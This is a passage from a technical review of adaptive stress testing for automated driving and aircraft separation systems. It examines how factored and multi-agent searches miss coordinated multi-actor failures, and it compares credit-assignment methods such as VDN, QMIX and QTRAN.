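Each c is a short manoeuvre from a fixed vocabulary. *INTERACT* describes the same structure in SMART, a widely used traffic model. This form satisfies the condition of independent disturbances, so the log-likelihood of a joint disturbance is a sum with one term per actor, which is convenient for adaptive stress testing. The actors still interact, because they all observe the shared history. If one car brakes, the probabilities of the other cars' manoeuvres change at the next step, so the actors' sequences over the whole run are dependent.

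Wang and colleagues' simulator has another drawback as a nominal disturbance model. Its training penalises collisions, which may reduce the probability of the kind of driving that a failure search needs.

*Trajeglish* chooses the agents' movements one after another within each step, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones:

p(x₁ | s) × p(x₂ | s, x₁) × p(x₃ | s, x₁, x₂) × …

The model chooses the agents' actions in order, each given the choices already made in that step. Any joint distribution can be written this way, so the model does not have to assume independence. In tests where the model controlled all the traffic, this improved the rate of collisions between vehicles, compared with a version that ignored choices made in the same step. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out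 that the order of the agents is arbitrary, and that the first one has to choose without knowing what the others will do. In a failure search, disturbing the first car would therefore affect the others within the same step, while disturbing the last would not affect them until the next step.

Learning the behaviour of all the agents jointly takes more data. *IntersectioNDE* (2025), which simulates busy urban intersections, notes that models trained on the joint distribution have trouble with new, complex scenes when data are limited. Evaluating joint behaviour also takes more computation. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), a second model scores how reasonable each possible next move looks. Scoring every combination of K moves for N agents would take Kᴺ evaluations, so the method scores each agent's moves against a sample of what the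 others might do. The paper argues that over such a short time, an agent's own move is the main cause of severe anomalies. This assumption is reasonable for rejecting absurd driving, but a failure search that used the same shortcut would assume away many of the interactions it should test.

Modelling the agents jointly does not guarantee that they react correctly either. Rahmani and colleagues warn that joint forecasting models learn which movements occur together in recorded traffic, not what causes them. If two cars in the recordings often brake together because of a red light, such a model may make the second car brake whenever the search makes the first one brake, even when the light is green.

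## Coordinated failures that separate searches miss

A subproblem with only one actor gives the system under test more room, a clearer view and fewer decisions than the full scene. Some failures happen only because a second actor takes up that room, hides a hazard or prompts a manoeuvre. These failures do not appear in the subproblem solutions, so combining the solutions does not recover them.

### Two cars that are harmless alone

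Suppose each of two cars independently misbehaves with probability 0.01 during a run, and the ego vehicle can escape one misbehaving car but not two. The ego vehicle always escapes in the simulation with car 1 alone, so v₁ = 0, and likewise v₂ = 0. The mean, maximum, sum and product rule all combine these values to give 0, but the true probability of a crash is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

If we add a third car that causes a crash by itself with probability 0.01, the fused estimate becomes 0.01 and the true value becomes 1 − 0.99 × 0.9999 = 0.010099, so the estimate is only 1% too low. An engineer comparing the estimate with the failure rate in ordinary simulation would need about four million runs for a gap this small to reach two standard errors.

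The search does worse than the estimate because the fused value depends only on car 3. The search therefore steers car 3 into a crash and leaves cars 1 and 2 at their nominal probabilities. If cars 1 and 2 misbehave well before the crash, they produce a joint failure in about one run in 10,000, which is no better than Monte Carlo. With an exact v, it would be one run in 100. If cars 1 and 2 arrive only after car 3 has gone by, the search never finds the joint failure, because car 3 never passes safely.

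After the engineers repair the fault that car 3 exposed, the joint failure accounts for 100% of failures, up from about 1%, and the factored search reports a risk of zero. A learned correction may not help either, because it learns only from failures that occur in its training runs.

Joint failures need not be rare in a crowded scene. If ten cars each misbehave independently with probability 0.01, and any two misbehaving cars are enough for a crash, the probability of a crash is about 0.0043, or 43 times the probability for a single pair.

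### What the second actor contributes

The most direct way for another actor to contribute to a crash is to block the ego vehicle's way out. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, trained simulated cars to provoke crashes that would be the ego vehicle's fault. The attackers earned 10 points for a collision but lost 10.5 for accelerating hard or changing lanes, so the penalty for a single abrupt manoeuvre exceeded the reward for a crash. On a highway, two attackers learned to box the ego vehicle in, one in front and one alongside. It tried to overtake between them and crashed. In other runs, the attackers occupied the neighbouring lane while the ego vehicle followed a third car. The ego vehicle did not slow down, so it ran into the car ahead.

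Other vehicles can also block the view. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to invent one main threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. An optimiser then adjusts the paths of background cars so that they leave the ego vehicle less room and block its line of sight. The team also recreated a hidden pedestrian on a closed road, where a real test vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 trials. A subproblem with only the ego vehicle and the pedestrian would leave out the truck that hides the pedestrian, unless the engineer treated the truck as part of the scenery.

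The truck behaves normally in this example. The pedestrian's disturbance alone causes the failure, so it is not strictly a coordinated failure, but a pairwise search still misses it. Keeping the other actors in each subproblem and letting them behave normally would reveal it, but would also make the state larger. It would not reveal the two-car failure if "normally" means without any disturbance.

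Some failures of aircraft collision avoidance require three aircraft. Aircraft equipped with ACAS X exchange messages in pairs to settle which one climbs and which one descends, so an aircraft can receive contradictory messages only if it encounters at least two others. It normally stays level while the others fly around it. In rare encounters, all three aircraft receive contradictory messages and then the same vertical instruction, so they converge without gaining separation in altitude. Adaptive stress testing of a prototype found near-collisions of this kind.

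A second actor can also start a failure by making the system react. In a merging test by Liu, Mu and colleagues, one attacker kept its distance ahead of the ego vehicle while another joined the road at a moment that made the ego vehicle change lanes to make room. The ego vehicle then hit a car slightly behind it in the next lane. That car had done nothing wrong, and in a simulation with that car alone, the ego vehicle would have had no reason to change lanes.

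The car's reaction may begin in perception. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) simulated pedestrians whose clothing carried a pattern meant to look like a stop sign to the car. A single pedestrian, walking or standing, never caused a false stop in ten runs. Two walking together caused false stops in five of ten runs, and two standing still caused none. Walking pairs in plain clothes caused one false stop in ten runs, and pairs wearing only part of the pattern, or a harmless picture of a flower, caused two or three. With so few runs, the evidence that a pair has more effect than one pedestrian is stronger than the evidence that the complete pattern matters.

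Finally, the other actors can collide with one another. *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (Groza, 2017) examines how small interventions, such as delaying a car's tail lights or falsifying its speedometer, can amplify chain collisions. Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 m behind car 1 and both are travelling at 29 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle takes one second to react. If car 1 brakes, it stops in 53 m. The ego vehicle needs 82 m and has 83 m, so it stops just in time. But if car 1 hits car 2 and comes to rest within 5 m, the ego vehicle has only 35 m and cannot stop in time.

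In the pairwise simulation, car 1 has nothing to hit and cannot stop faster than its brakes allow, so v₁ = 0. An engineer may also want to count crashes that the ego vehicle causes without being hit, such as when its sudden braking makes the two cars behind it collide, but no pairwise state includes both of those cars.

### Actors that have to match

Even an exact failure probability function does not help if the search then picks each actor's disturbance independently. Suppose that five ships block a channel if they all turn to port or all turn to starboard, but that a gap opens if any one of them turns the other way. If each ship chooses a side with probability 1/2, all five match with probability

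2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16.

For ten ships, the probability that all turn the same way is 1/512. The search could favour one side, so that each ship turns to port with probability q. For five ships, the chance of a match is then q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵, which rises to 59% at q = 0.9. But all five then turn to starboard only once in 100,000 runs. Independent choices can make one of the two failures common only by making the other rare. A joint distribution could choose "all port" half the time and "all starboard" the other half, and every run would fail.

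Fusing values avoids this problem because it scores all 32 joint choices, whereas a separate stored policy for each ship does not. Separate policies have this limit even when they are trained together, as long as the ships choose independently. The limit matters less if the ships choose one after another, because the later ones can follow the first.

### One disturbed car per time step

Corso and colleagues let at most one car deviate in each 0.18-second step of the left-turn scene. They count 28 options per step, down from 2,401, but this includes "no disturbance" once for each of the four cars, so only 25 are distinct. If the cars deviate independently, two or more rarely do so in the same step, but about 6% of ordinary 19-step runs, the length of the study's sample collision, would contain at least one such step. The restricted search cannot generate those runs.

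For finding failures, disturbing one car at a time can often closely substitute for disturbing both at once. Two cars can switch on misleading turn signals 0.18 seconds apart, and because a signal stays on, both are soon misleading at once. Two cars can also speed up in alternate steps, and if each receives a major speed-up of 3 m/s² every other step, its average extra acceleration is 1.5 m/s², the same as from a medium speed-up in every step. Under the study's probabilities, the alternating version is nearly ten times as likely per step as medium speed-ups to both cars at once, because it needs one disturbance of probability 0.001 instead of two of probability 0.01 each.

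Larger sustained changes have no such substitute. The table shows the most the cars can gain over 19 steps if they take equal turns with major speed-ups. The figures leave out the driver model's tendency to return each car to its desired speed.

| Cars taking turns | Extra speed per car | Extra distance per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 m/s | 17.5 m |
| 2 | 5.1 m/s | 8.8 m |
| 4 | 2.6 m/s | 4.4 m |

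The restriction limits the combined gain of all the cars to 17.5 m, whatever the order of the turns, whereas without it every car could gain that much. The search therefore cannot find a failure that requires two cars to each arrive 15 m early.

How much this matters depends on the nominal model. The study's model draws each step independently, so 19 major speed-ups in a row are almost impossible even for one car, and leaving out cases where two cars do this loses almost nothing. Real drivers who accelerate tend to keep accelerating for several seconds, and two may easily do so at the same time. In a model with this persistence, the same restriction would exclude ordinary traffic.

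The restriction also lets the ego vehicle respond between deviations. It recalculates its acceleration at every step, so it can react to the first car 0.18 seconds before the second one deviates. Braking at its comfortable rate for that long changes its speed by only 0.36 m/s. But under the junction rules the vehicle either brakes for a conflict or doesn't, so a single step could change the outcome when it is near the threshold for braking.

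A probability estimate from separate searches omits every failure that contains simultaneous deviations, so finding a close substitute for such a failure is not enough. The method that matches the sum rule would avoid this omission by steering one car per step while the others follow the nominal model.

### One adversary against several

Several studies have counted failures with one adversary and then with more. An increase in failures does not prove coordination, because two adversaries also have two separate chances to hit the ego vehicle. *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 485 scenes based on recorded traffic. Its method uses a language model to write the rule that picks the attackers, then gives each attacker a path that is plausible and likely to hit the ego vehicle. The method is a kind of factored search, because it assumes the vehicles' futures are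 independent and can therefore choose each path separately.

In one version of the test, the ego vehicle followed its recorded path. Randomly chosen attackers hit it in 18.1% of scenes with one attacker, 39.0% with two and 51.7% with three, so the collision rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of attackers. A vehicle on a fixed path cannot swerve away from one car into another, so the extra collisions probably occurred because each added attacker had its own chance of hitting it. The next table shows the results when the language model's rule chose the attackers, along with some results from Liu, Mu and colleagues.

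| Ego vehicle and setting | One attacker | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path (Mei and colleagues) | 63.5% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| Learned driver (Mei and colleagues) | 45.0% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Policy-gradient driver, merging (Liu, Mu and colleagues) | 0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Policy-gradient driver, roundabout (Liu, Mu and colleagues) | 1.6% | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| Q-learning driver, highway (Liu, Mu and colleagues) | 13.6% | 27.8% | 58.2% |
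| Q-learning driver, roundabout (Liu, Mu and colleagues) | 8.6% | 7.3% | 20.8% |

Adding a fourth and fifth attacker did not raise the learned driver's collision rate above 54.8%. The search may have already found every collision it could by choosing paths separately, though in some scenes a collision may have been impossible.

The merging result is the best evidence here for failures that only several attackers can produce. A single trained attacker never succeeded against the policy-gradient driver, even with the other cars present as ordinary traffic. This is a stricter test than comparing against a pairwise simulation, which would remove those cars. Still, the result comes from one training method, and a better single attacker might have succeeded.

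Adding an attacker can make the search less successful. Liu, Mu and colleagues tested four driving policies in three settings, with one, two and three attackers. The success rate fell in three of the 24 cases where they added an attacker. An extra attacker could always drive like ordinary traffic, so an ideal search would do at least about as well with it. The drops suggest that the larger search problem was harder to learn.

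Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, measure the second attacker's effect more directly by comparing the ego vehicle's performance when both cars attack with its performance when one of them returns to normal driving. The second attacker made the ego vehicle perform worse in about 34% of scenes. A learned planner scored 75.86 in normal traffic, 74.40 with one attacker and 69.60 when the method always used two. Two attackers therefore lowered the score by more than four times as much as one did. The score combines progress, collisions and other measures, so the drop is not a direct measure of additional crashes.

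The choice of partner mattered too. A version of the method that did not learn which partners suited the first attacker still used a pair in 76% of scenes, but lowered the score only to 73.60. Nie and colleagues point out that a partner may be weak alone but critical in combination. A search that ranks cars by their separate vᵢ would tend to overlook such a partner. Forcing a pair in every scene also made the traffic less realistic, so part of the damage came from driving that engineers might reject as implausible.

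Other comparisons support the same conclusion, but more weakly. For LMDrive, a driving system based on a vision-language model, Liu, Guo and colleagues report a driving score of 87.7 without adversaries, 83.7 with one adversary and 80.4 when background cars help that adversary. The reported spreads for the last two scores are 4.7 and 5.5, both larger than the 3.3-point difference between the scores. In the master's thesis *Aggressiveness-regulated Multi-agent Stress Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhou finds that multi-agent learning uncovers more complex accidents than single-agent learning but requires more computation. In the ACAS X tests, the search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Different models generated the two sets of encounters, so the extra aircraft may not explain the difference.

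### Failures that exist only in a subproblem

Removing actors can also create failures. In the left-turn scene, the pairwise simulation with the last of the four cars may have the ego vehicle turn in front of that car and get hit if the car speeds up. In the full scene, the same speed-up normally does no harm because the ego vehicle is still waiting for the earlier cars.

The collision rates under ordinary simulation are consistent with this effect. Corso and colleagues found collisions in 0.8% of runs with one other car and 0.11% of runs with four. If each of the four cars had a 0.8% risk of collision, the product rule would give 3.2%, about 29 times the observed rate. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different starting positions, and the risk for each pair in the larger scene may have been well below 0.8%.

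Extra adversaries can have a similar protective effect. In tests by Liu, Guo and colleagues, the collision rate was 80.3% with two background cars supporting the main adversary, 82.0% with four and 78.1% with six. They suggest that the six cars interfered with one another and that their odd behaviour made the ego vehicle more cautious. The optimiser may have contributed, because it scores each background car's path against the ego vehicle and the main adversary but not against the other background cars.

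False alarms are much easier to discover than missed failures. An engineer can replay the disturbances from a crash found in a pairwise search in the full scene and check whether the crash still happens, but a missed failure leaves nothing to replay. False alarms also provide more evidence for a learned correction, since every harmless run through a state estimated to be dangerous suggests that the estimate is too high.

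But until the estimate improves, false alarms take up much of the search. Suppose car 4 has a pairwise failure probability of 0.05 but poses no risk in the full scene, while car 1 has a real risk of 0.01. A search that picks cars in proportion to these values would steer car 4 at 83% of steps.

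## Training one disturbance policy per actor in the full simulation

Pairwise searches misjudge the full scene because they leave actors out. An engineer can instead keep every actor in the simulation and split only the disturbance policy. Each actor i then has its own policy πᵢ, which takes in that actor's observations oᵢ and gives a probability for each of its disturbances. The probability of a joint disturbance is the product

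π(x | s) = π₁(x₁ | o₁) × … × π_M(x_M | o_M).

All the training runs use the full scene, so the policies learn from how the system under test handles several actors at once, and nothing needs to be fused afterwards. The difficulty is instead in the training, because each policy improves by trial and error while the others are also changing. A disturbance that was useless early on may become valuable later, or the reverse.

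### A stress test with many aircraft

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applies this approach to air traffic. The system under test is a learned program that keeps aircraft apart by advising them to change speed. Many aircraft carry it, so each scene contains several copies of it as well as several actors. A failure is a conflict, in which two aircraft come too close.

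The simulated airspace has two routes that cross. In each run, 30 Airbus A320s enter it at intervals of four to six minutes and stay on their routes. Every 12 seconds, each actor slows down, keeps its speed or accelerates. It observes its own position and speed and those of the five closest aircraft. Its reward depends on d, the distance in nautical miles to the nearest aircraft:

- 1 if d is below 3;
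- α + δd if d is between 3 and 10, with the constants α and δ chosen to keep the reward between 0 and 1;
- 0 if d is 10 or more.

Unlike the reward in the original adaptive stress testing, this one has no log-likelihood term, so the search does not favour likely failures. Each actor earns reward only for its own closeness to another aircraft, and the reward is the same if that aircraft is another actor.

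All the actors share one neural network. During training, a central learner collects every actor's experience and updates the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. During a test, each actor runs its own copy of the network on its own observations. This arrangement, *centralised training with decentralised execution*, lets an engineer add actors without training a new network. Guo and colleagues also assigned the roles at random in each training run. With fixed roles, the network might have learned behaviour that works only when, for example, the leading aircraft is the one under test.

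The table shows the number of aircraft that had a conflict per run, averaged over 200 runs. The figures in brackets are for actors that chose their actions at random.

| Conflict between | 1 actor | 2 actors | 5 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actors | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.16 (0.40) |
| An actor and a tested aircraft | 1.84 (1.03) | 3.52 (1.88) | 4.97 (4.53) |
| Two tested aircraft | 0.18 (0.17) | 0.34 (0.21) | 0.17 (0.27) |
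| Any two aircraft | 2.02 (1.20) | 3.89 (2.12) | 5.30 (5.20) |

An actor's part in a run ends at its first conflict. If the count includes both aircraft in a conflict, one actor can add only about two to it, so a count of 1.84 means that a single trained actor caused a conflict in roughly nine out of ten runs. Because one actor was usually enough to cause a conflict, this is a weak test of whether separate policies can find coordinated failures.

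With five actors, training brought almost no benefit. That run may have been unlucky, because five trained actors scored 9.11 in a similar test, against 5.56 for random actions. That test included one aircraft that had lost communication and held a constant speed. Guo and colleagues ran 12 tests of this kind, with one to ten such aircraft, and the trained actors beat the random ones in 11.

The trained actors also usually caused more conflicts between two tested aircraft, which Guo and colleagues attribute to cooperation among the actors. But in a test with two aircraft out of communication, a single trained actor also raised the figure for these conflicts, from 0.11 to 0.27. An actor gets no reward for such a conflict unless it is close to another aircraft itself, so these conflicts are probably a by-product.

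The network that steers the actors is the first of three solvers in the study. The second, a static solver, changes the settings of the scene and leaves every aircraft under the control of the system under test. It fits a Gaussian process, which predicts the number of failures μ(x) for an untried setting x and the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction. It then tries the setting with the highest μ(x) + kσ(x). When it searched over the minimum airspeed, it found a setting with 1.60 failed aircraft per run, against 1.00 for random search. When it also searched over the maximum airspeed, it reached 5.40 against 2.60. The third solver, a hybrid, chooses the minimum airspeed and the number of actors in the same way, then uses the trained network to steer the actors. It reached 7.00 against 4.80, after getting stuck in several local optima.

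These results come from the worst settings each search found, so they are not directly comparable with the averages in the table. Still, with no actors, two badly chosen speed limits produced about as many failures as five trained actors did under the normal limits, which a search over the actors' behaviour alone would have missed.

Guo and colleagues did not compare their method with a single policy that controls all the actors jointly, so the study does not measure what is lost by splitting the policy.

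### Learning from one shared reward

Rewarding each actor only for its own conflicts gives it no incentive to help another actor cause one. The alternative is to give all the actors the same reward when a crash happens, but it is then unclear from the reward which of them contributed. This is the *credit assignment* problem. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe one result, the "lazy agent". After one agent has learned something useful, another may stop learning because its exploration mostly disrupts the first.

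Their remedy, known as VDN, writes the value of a joint action as a sum:

Q_tot(x) = Q₁(x₁) + Q₂(x₂) + … + Q_M(x_M).

Each Qᵢ depends only on what agent i has observed and done. VDN training compares the sum of the Qᵢ with the shared reward and adjusts all the terms together, so no agent needs a reward of its own. The planning methods that add up utilities learn each utility separately.

After training, each agent takes the action with the highest Qᵢ. For this to work, the individual best actions must together form the best joint action:

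argmax Q_tot(x) = (argmax Q₁(x₁), …, argmax Q_M(x_M)).

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition *Individual-Global-Max*. A sum always satisfies it, as does any formula in which raising one Qᵢ never lowers the total (∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0). *QMIX* (2018) requires only that the total never falls in this way, and learns the formula with a neural network.

A small game from the QMIX paper shows why the extra freedom matters. One of two players first picks a safe state, where every outcome gives a reward of 7, or a risky one. In the risky state, the players get 8 if both choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The first B therefore adds 1 and the second adds 7, but VDN's sum must give one player's B the same value whatever the other player does. VDN valued the best risky outcome at 6.51, so it chose the safe state. QMIX valued that outcome at 8.00 and chose the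 risky state. Two players who learned independently valued B at about 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. A failure search could make VDN's mistake by favouring a crash that needs one car over a higher-scoring crash that needs two.

QMIX is also limited, because its formula requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever the others do. Son and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players each choose A, B or C. They get 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so A is the best choice if the partner chooses A and the worst otherwise. QMIX gave all five outcomes that involve an A a value of about −8, their average, and so avoided A, as did VDN. Both methods had tried every combination many times, so the cause was the form of the value function, not a shortage of data.

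QTRAN drops the restriction and learns an unrestricted joint value Q(x) alongside the separate Qᵢ. When the agents observe everything, the sum of the Qᵢ must equal Q(x) at the best joint action and be at least as high as Q(x) everywhere else. These conditions are enough to make the individual choices correct, and QTRAN found the 8.

Son and colleagues also tested a hunting game in which the team earned 1 when at least two predators caught the prey together and lost P when one caught it alone. With four predators, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey when P was 1 or 1.5. At 1.5, the basic version of QTRAN did not reach a positive score either, but a variant with a stricter condition kept improving.

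### A crash that needs two actors

The same trap can appear in adaptive stress testing. Suppose that a crash earns a bonus of R = 100 and requires both of two actors to be disturbed in the same step. Each disturbance has a nominal probability of 0.01, so choosing it instead of "no disturbance" lowers the log-likelihood by

c = ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

The table gives the total reward, relative to leaving both actors alone.

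| | Actor 2 undisturbed | Actor 2 disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Actor 1 undisturbed | 0 | −4.6 |
| Actor 1 disturbed | −4.6 | 90.8 |

If actor 2's policy chooses the disturbance with probability q, actor 1 gains qR − c on average by choosing it too. At the nominal q = 0.01, this is 1 − 4.6 = −3.6, so an independent learner learns not to choose the disturbance. The expected gain is zero at q = c/R = 0.046. When both actors' probabilities are above this value, each actor's learning raises the other's expected gain, and both end up causing the crash. When both are below it, each actor's learning lowers the other's expected gain until both stop choosing the disturbance, even though choosing it together would yield a return of about 91.

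An additive value function does not change the threshold. If the actors explore independently, the sum that best fits the rewards assigns actor 1's disturbance a value equal to the average difference it makes to the reward, which is again qR − c.

A monotonic function, like the one in QMIX, does better here. It cannot represent the table exactly, because the better choice for actor 1 depends on actor 2, but it can keep the large bonus by getting the small penalties wrong. (In the game with A, B and C, the penalties were larger than the prize, so the best fit lost the prize.) With unlimited data, the monotonic function with the smallest squared error favours the crash for any q above about 0.0046, a tenth of the additive threshold. Data would be scarce, however, because at q = 0.01 the two disturbances coincide once in 10,000 attempts.

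If the crash needs k actors, the gain from joining in is q^(k−1)R − c. The table shows how quickly it shrinks.

| Actors needed | Gain if the others disturb at q = 0.5 | Break-even q | Reward for acting jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.4 | 0.05 | 90.8 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 0.21 | 86.2 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 0.36 | 81.6 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.46 | 77.0 |
| 6 | −1.5 | 0.54 | 72.4 |

Learners that start by choosing the disturbance half the time would therefore find a five-actor failure but not a six-actor one, although the reward for the six-actor failure is almost as high. One half is also a high starting probability. With seven options per car, as in the left-turn scene, uniform exploration picks any particular disturbance with probability 1/7, and the gain is then 9.7 for two cars and −2.6 for three.

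The engineer can extend the limit on the number of actors by increasing the bonus R. At q = 0.5, a bonus of 1,000 would raise the limit from five actors to eight. But a larger bonus also makes the log-likelihood matter less by comparison, so the learners have more trouble distinguishing likely failures from unlikely ones.

### Relative overgeneralisation

Researchers on cooperative learning call this trap *relative overgeneralisation*. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the idea to a 2006 study by Panait and colleagues, and describes the typical case as an agent being punished when other agents fail to coordinate. According to *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018), it occurs when agents settle on a worse joint outcome because their actions in it do better when the others behave arbitrarily. In the crash example, "no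 disturbance" does better against a partner who rarely joins in.

The trap affects policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, as well as methods that learn Q-values. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* shows this analytically for policy-gradient methods, and Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found the trap in experiments with both kinds of method. PPO is a policy-gradient method, so the trap could have affected the aircraft test if its reward had penalised the actors for unlikely behaviour. Without that penalty, an actor lost no reward by disturbing alone.

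Shi and Liu address this by training on an easier reward first, then carrying over the learned values and stored experience to the real one. In a failure search, the easier reward could leave out the log-likelihood. That sets c to 0, so joining in has a positive expected gain at any q above zero. The engineer could restore the log-likelihood term once the actors had found the crash.

Other remedies make the learners more optimistic. A *lenient* learner ignores many of its bad results early in training, assuming that its partners were still exploring. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies a dilemma when rewards are partly random. The learner can stay lenient and be misled by lucky results, or average its results and fall into the trap. The dilemma would be less of a problem in a deterministic simulator where every actor has a learned policy,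 because luck would come only from the other learners' choices, and leniency should exploit that kind of luck.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes MaxMax Q-learning, which is optimistic in a similar way. It samples several possible next states and learns from the one with the highest value. In the crash example, actor 1 would judge its disturbance by what happens when actor 2 joins in, if the samples include that case.

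*Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) proves that agents avoid the trap if each one models the others' behaviour consistently with what they will actually do. Fully independent learners cannot ensure this. The actors could instead choose in turn within each step, so that each sees the choices already made.

### Comparisons with joint training

*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) compared jointly and independently trained cars in a driving simulator. Its method uses MADDPG, which gives each car its own policy. During training, a *critic* network estimates values from the states and actions of all the cars. Three cars learn to approach and surround the ego vehicle. When one gets close enough, hand-written rules make it cut in, brake or overtake, following patterns from studies of real crashes. Liang and Zheng trained the policies in about 15 minutes because they used a simplified world without roads.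 *AED* (2025), which trains two or three adversarial cars with a multi-agent version of PPO, ran 10 million training steps for each policy.

The intelligent driver model controlled the ego vehicle on four-lane roads. In the study, a run counted as a violation if the ego vehicle crashed or drove very abnormally because of at least two nearby cars. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| Road | Trained jointly | Trained independently | Random actions |
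|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Roundabout | 10.3% | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| Merge | 11.1% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| T-intersection | 11.1% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Circular | 14.9% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Intersection | 9.3% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Mixed | 13.0% | 7.9% | 0.8% |

Joint training more than doubled the rate at the T-intersection and made no difference at the merge. A merge forces cars together anyway, so they have less need to learn how to surround the ego vehicle. Some of the gap on the other roads may come from the reward for surrounding the ego vehicle rather than from the critic, because Liang and Zheng removed all the cooperative parts of the method from the independent version.

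The ideal way to measure how much separate policies lose is to compare them with the best possible joint policy. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a maintenance problem small enough to solve almost exactly. Each of the system's four components has its own agent, which decides when to inspect and repair it. The separate agents' results were on average 0.3% worse than the near-optimal joint policy when the system needed all four components to work, and 10.3% worse when one working component was enough. In the latter case, the best algorithm was 6.3% worse.

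The second system fails only if all four components fail together, much as a coordinated failure needs several disturbances. The comparison with a failure search is loose, because the maintenance agents try to prevent failure. But separate agents do well when each component matters by itself and worse when its value depends on the others, which fits the theory. Bhustali and colleagues also analyse a one-step version of the problem and find that additive and monotonic value functions can be suboptimal in systems with this kind of redundancy.

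### Crediting each attacker

Nie and colleagues measured how much credit assignment matters when two cars attack. One shared network drives all the traffic, and a label tells it whether each car should attack or drive normally. To work out an attacker's credit, they rerun the scene with some of the labels switched back to normal. Writing U(A) for the ego vehicle's score when the cars in set A attack, they compute two quantities:

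- the *leave-one-out* credit of car i, U(A without i) − U(A);
- the *team* credit, U(no attackers) − U(A).

Each attacker's reward is a weighted sum of the two. Suppose that a crash lowers the ego vehicle's score by 100.

| Cause of the crash | Leave-one-out, car 1 | Leave-one-out, car 2 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars needed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Either car enough | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Car 1 alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |

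The team credit alone would reward car 2 for a crash it had nothing to do with, and the leave-one-out credit alone would give neither car anything when either could have caused the crash on its own. With two attackers, computing both credits takes three extra runs for each training run.

In normal traffic, the ego planner's average reward in the worst fifth of scenes was 0.926. Attackers that all received the same reward for the scene lowered it to 0.897, and attackers with individual credit lowered it to 0.776, a drop about five times as large. The shared reward also made the driving much less realistic. The average displacement error, which measures how far simulated paths stray from recorded ones, was 11.8 with the shared reward and 1.55 with individual credit.

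Better credit assignment would not by itself change the threshold in the crash example. Nie and colleagues show that their role-switched terms reduce noise in the learning signal without changing its average direction, so an actor whose partner rarely joins in would still lose by disturbing. Their method avoids this problem by choosing two cars before the run and giving both the attacking role. Neither car then has to discover by chance that the other will take part, but the method has to pick the right pair.

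## Searching small groups of actors and measuring what was missed

*Partial factoring* is a compromise between one search per actor and one search for all of them. Each subproblem contains the system under test and a small group of actors, so the search can find failures that need every member of the group. The table gives the number of joint disturbances per time step for 20 actors with seven disturbances each.

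| Actors per group | Groups | Joint disturbances per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| 2 | 190 | 49 | 9,310 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 343 | 391,020 |
| 20 | 1 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁶ |

The number of states is a tighter limit. Corso and colleagues used 900 states per vehicle in the left-turn scene. At that resolution, the ego vehicle and two other cars have 900³ = 7.3 × 10⁸ joint states. A table for one pair of cars takes 5.8 gigabytes, and each pass of dynamic programming takes 3.6 × 10¹⁰ simulator steps, 6,300 times as many as for a single car. The tables for the six pairs in the four-car scene would take 35 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary computer. For 20 cars, the tables for all pairs would take 1.1 terabytes, although one table could serve every pair if the cars were interchangeable. A table for a single group of three would take 5.2 terabytes.

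Pair solutions also need a different fusion rule. Each of 20 cars belongs to 19 pairs, so adding up the pair probabilities would count each car's separate risk 19 times. If vᵢⱼ is the failure probability with cars i and j both present, an engineer can add only what the pair contributes beyond its members:

ṽ = Σᵢ vᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢⱼ − vᵢ − vⱼ).

If two cars are harmless alone, the whole estimate comes from the second sum. That sum can also be negative, when one car's presence keeps the ego vehicle out of another's way. The formula is exact for two actors but omits effects that arise only with three or more. If many pairs have negative terms, the estimate may fall below zero, so the search needs to set a small positive minimum for it.

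### Choosing joint disturbances with a graph

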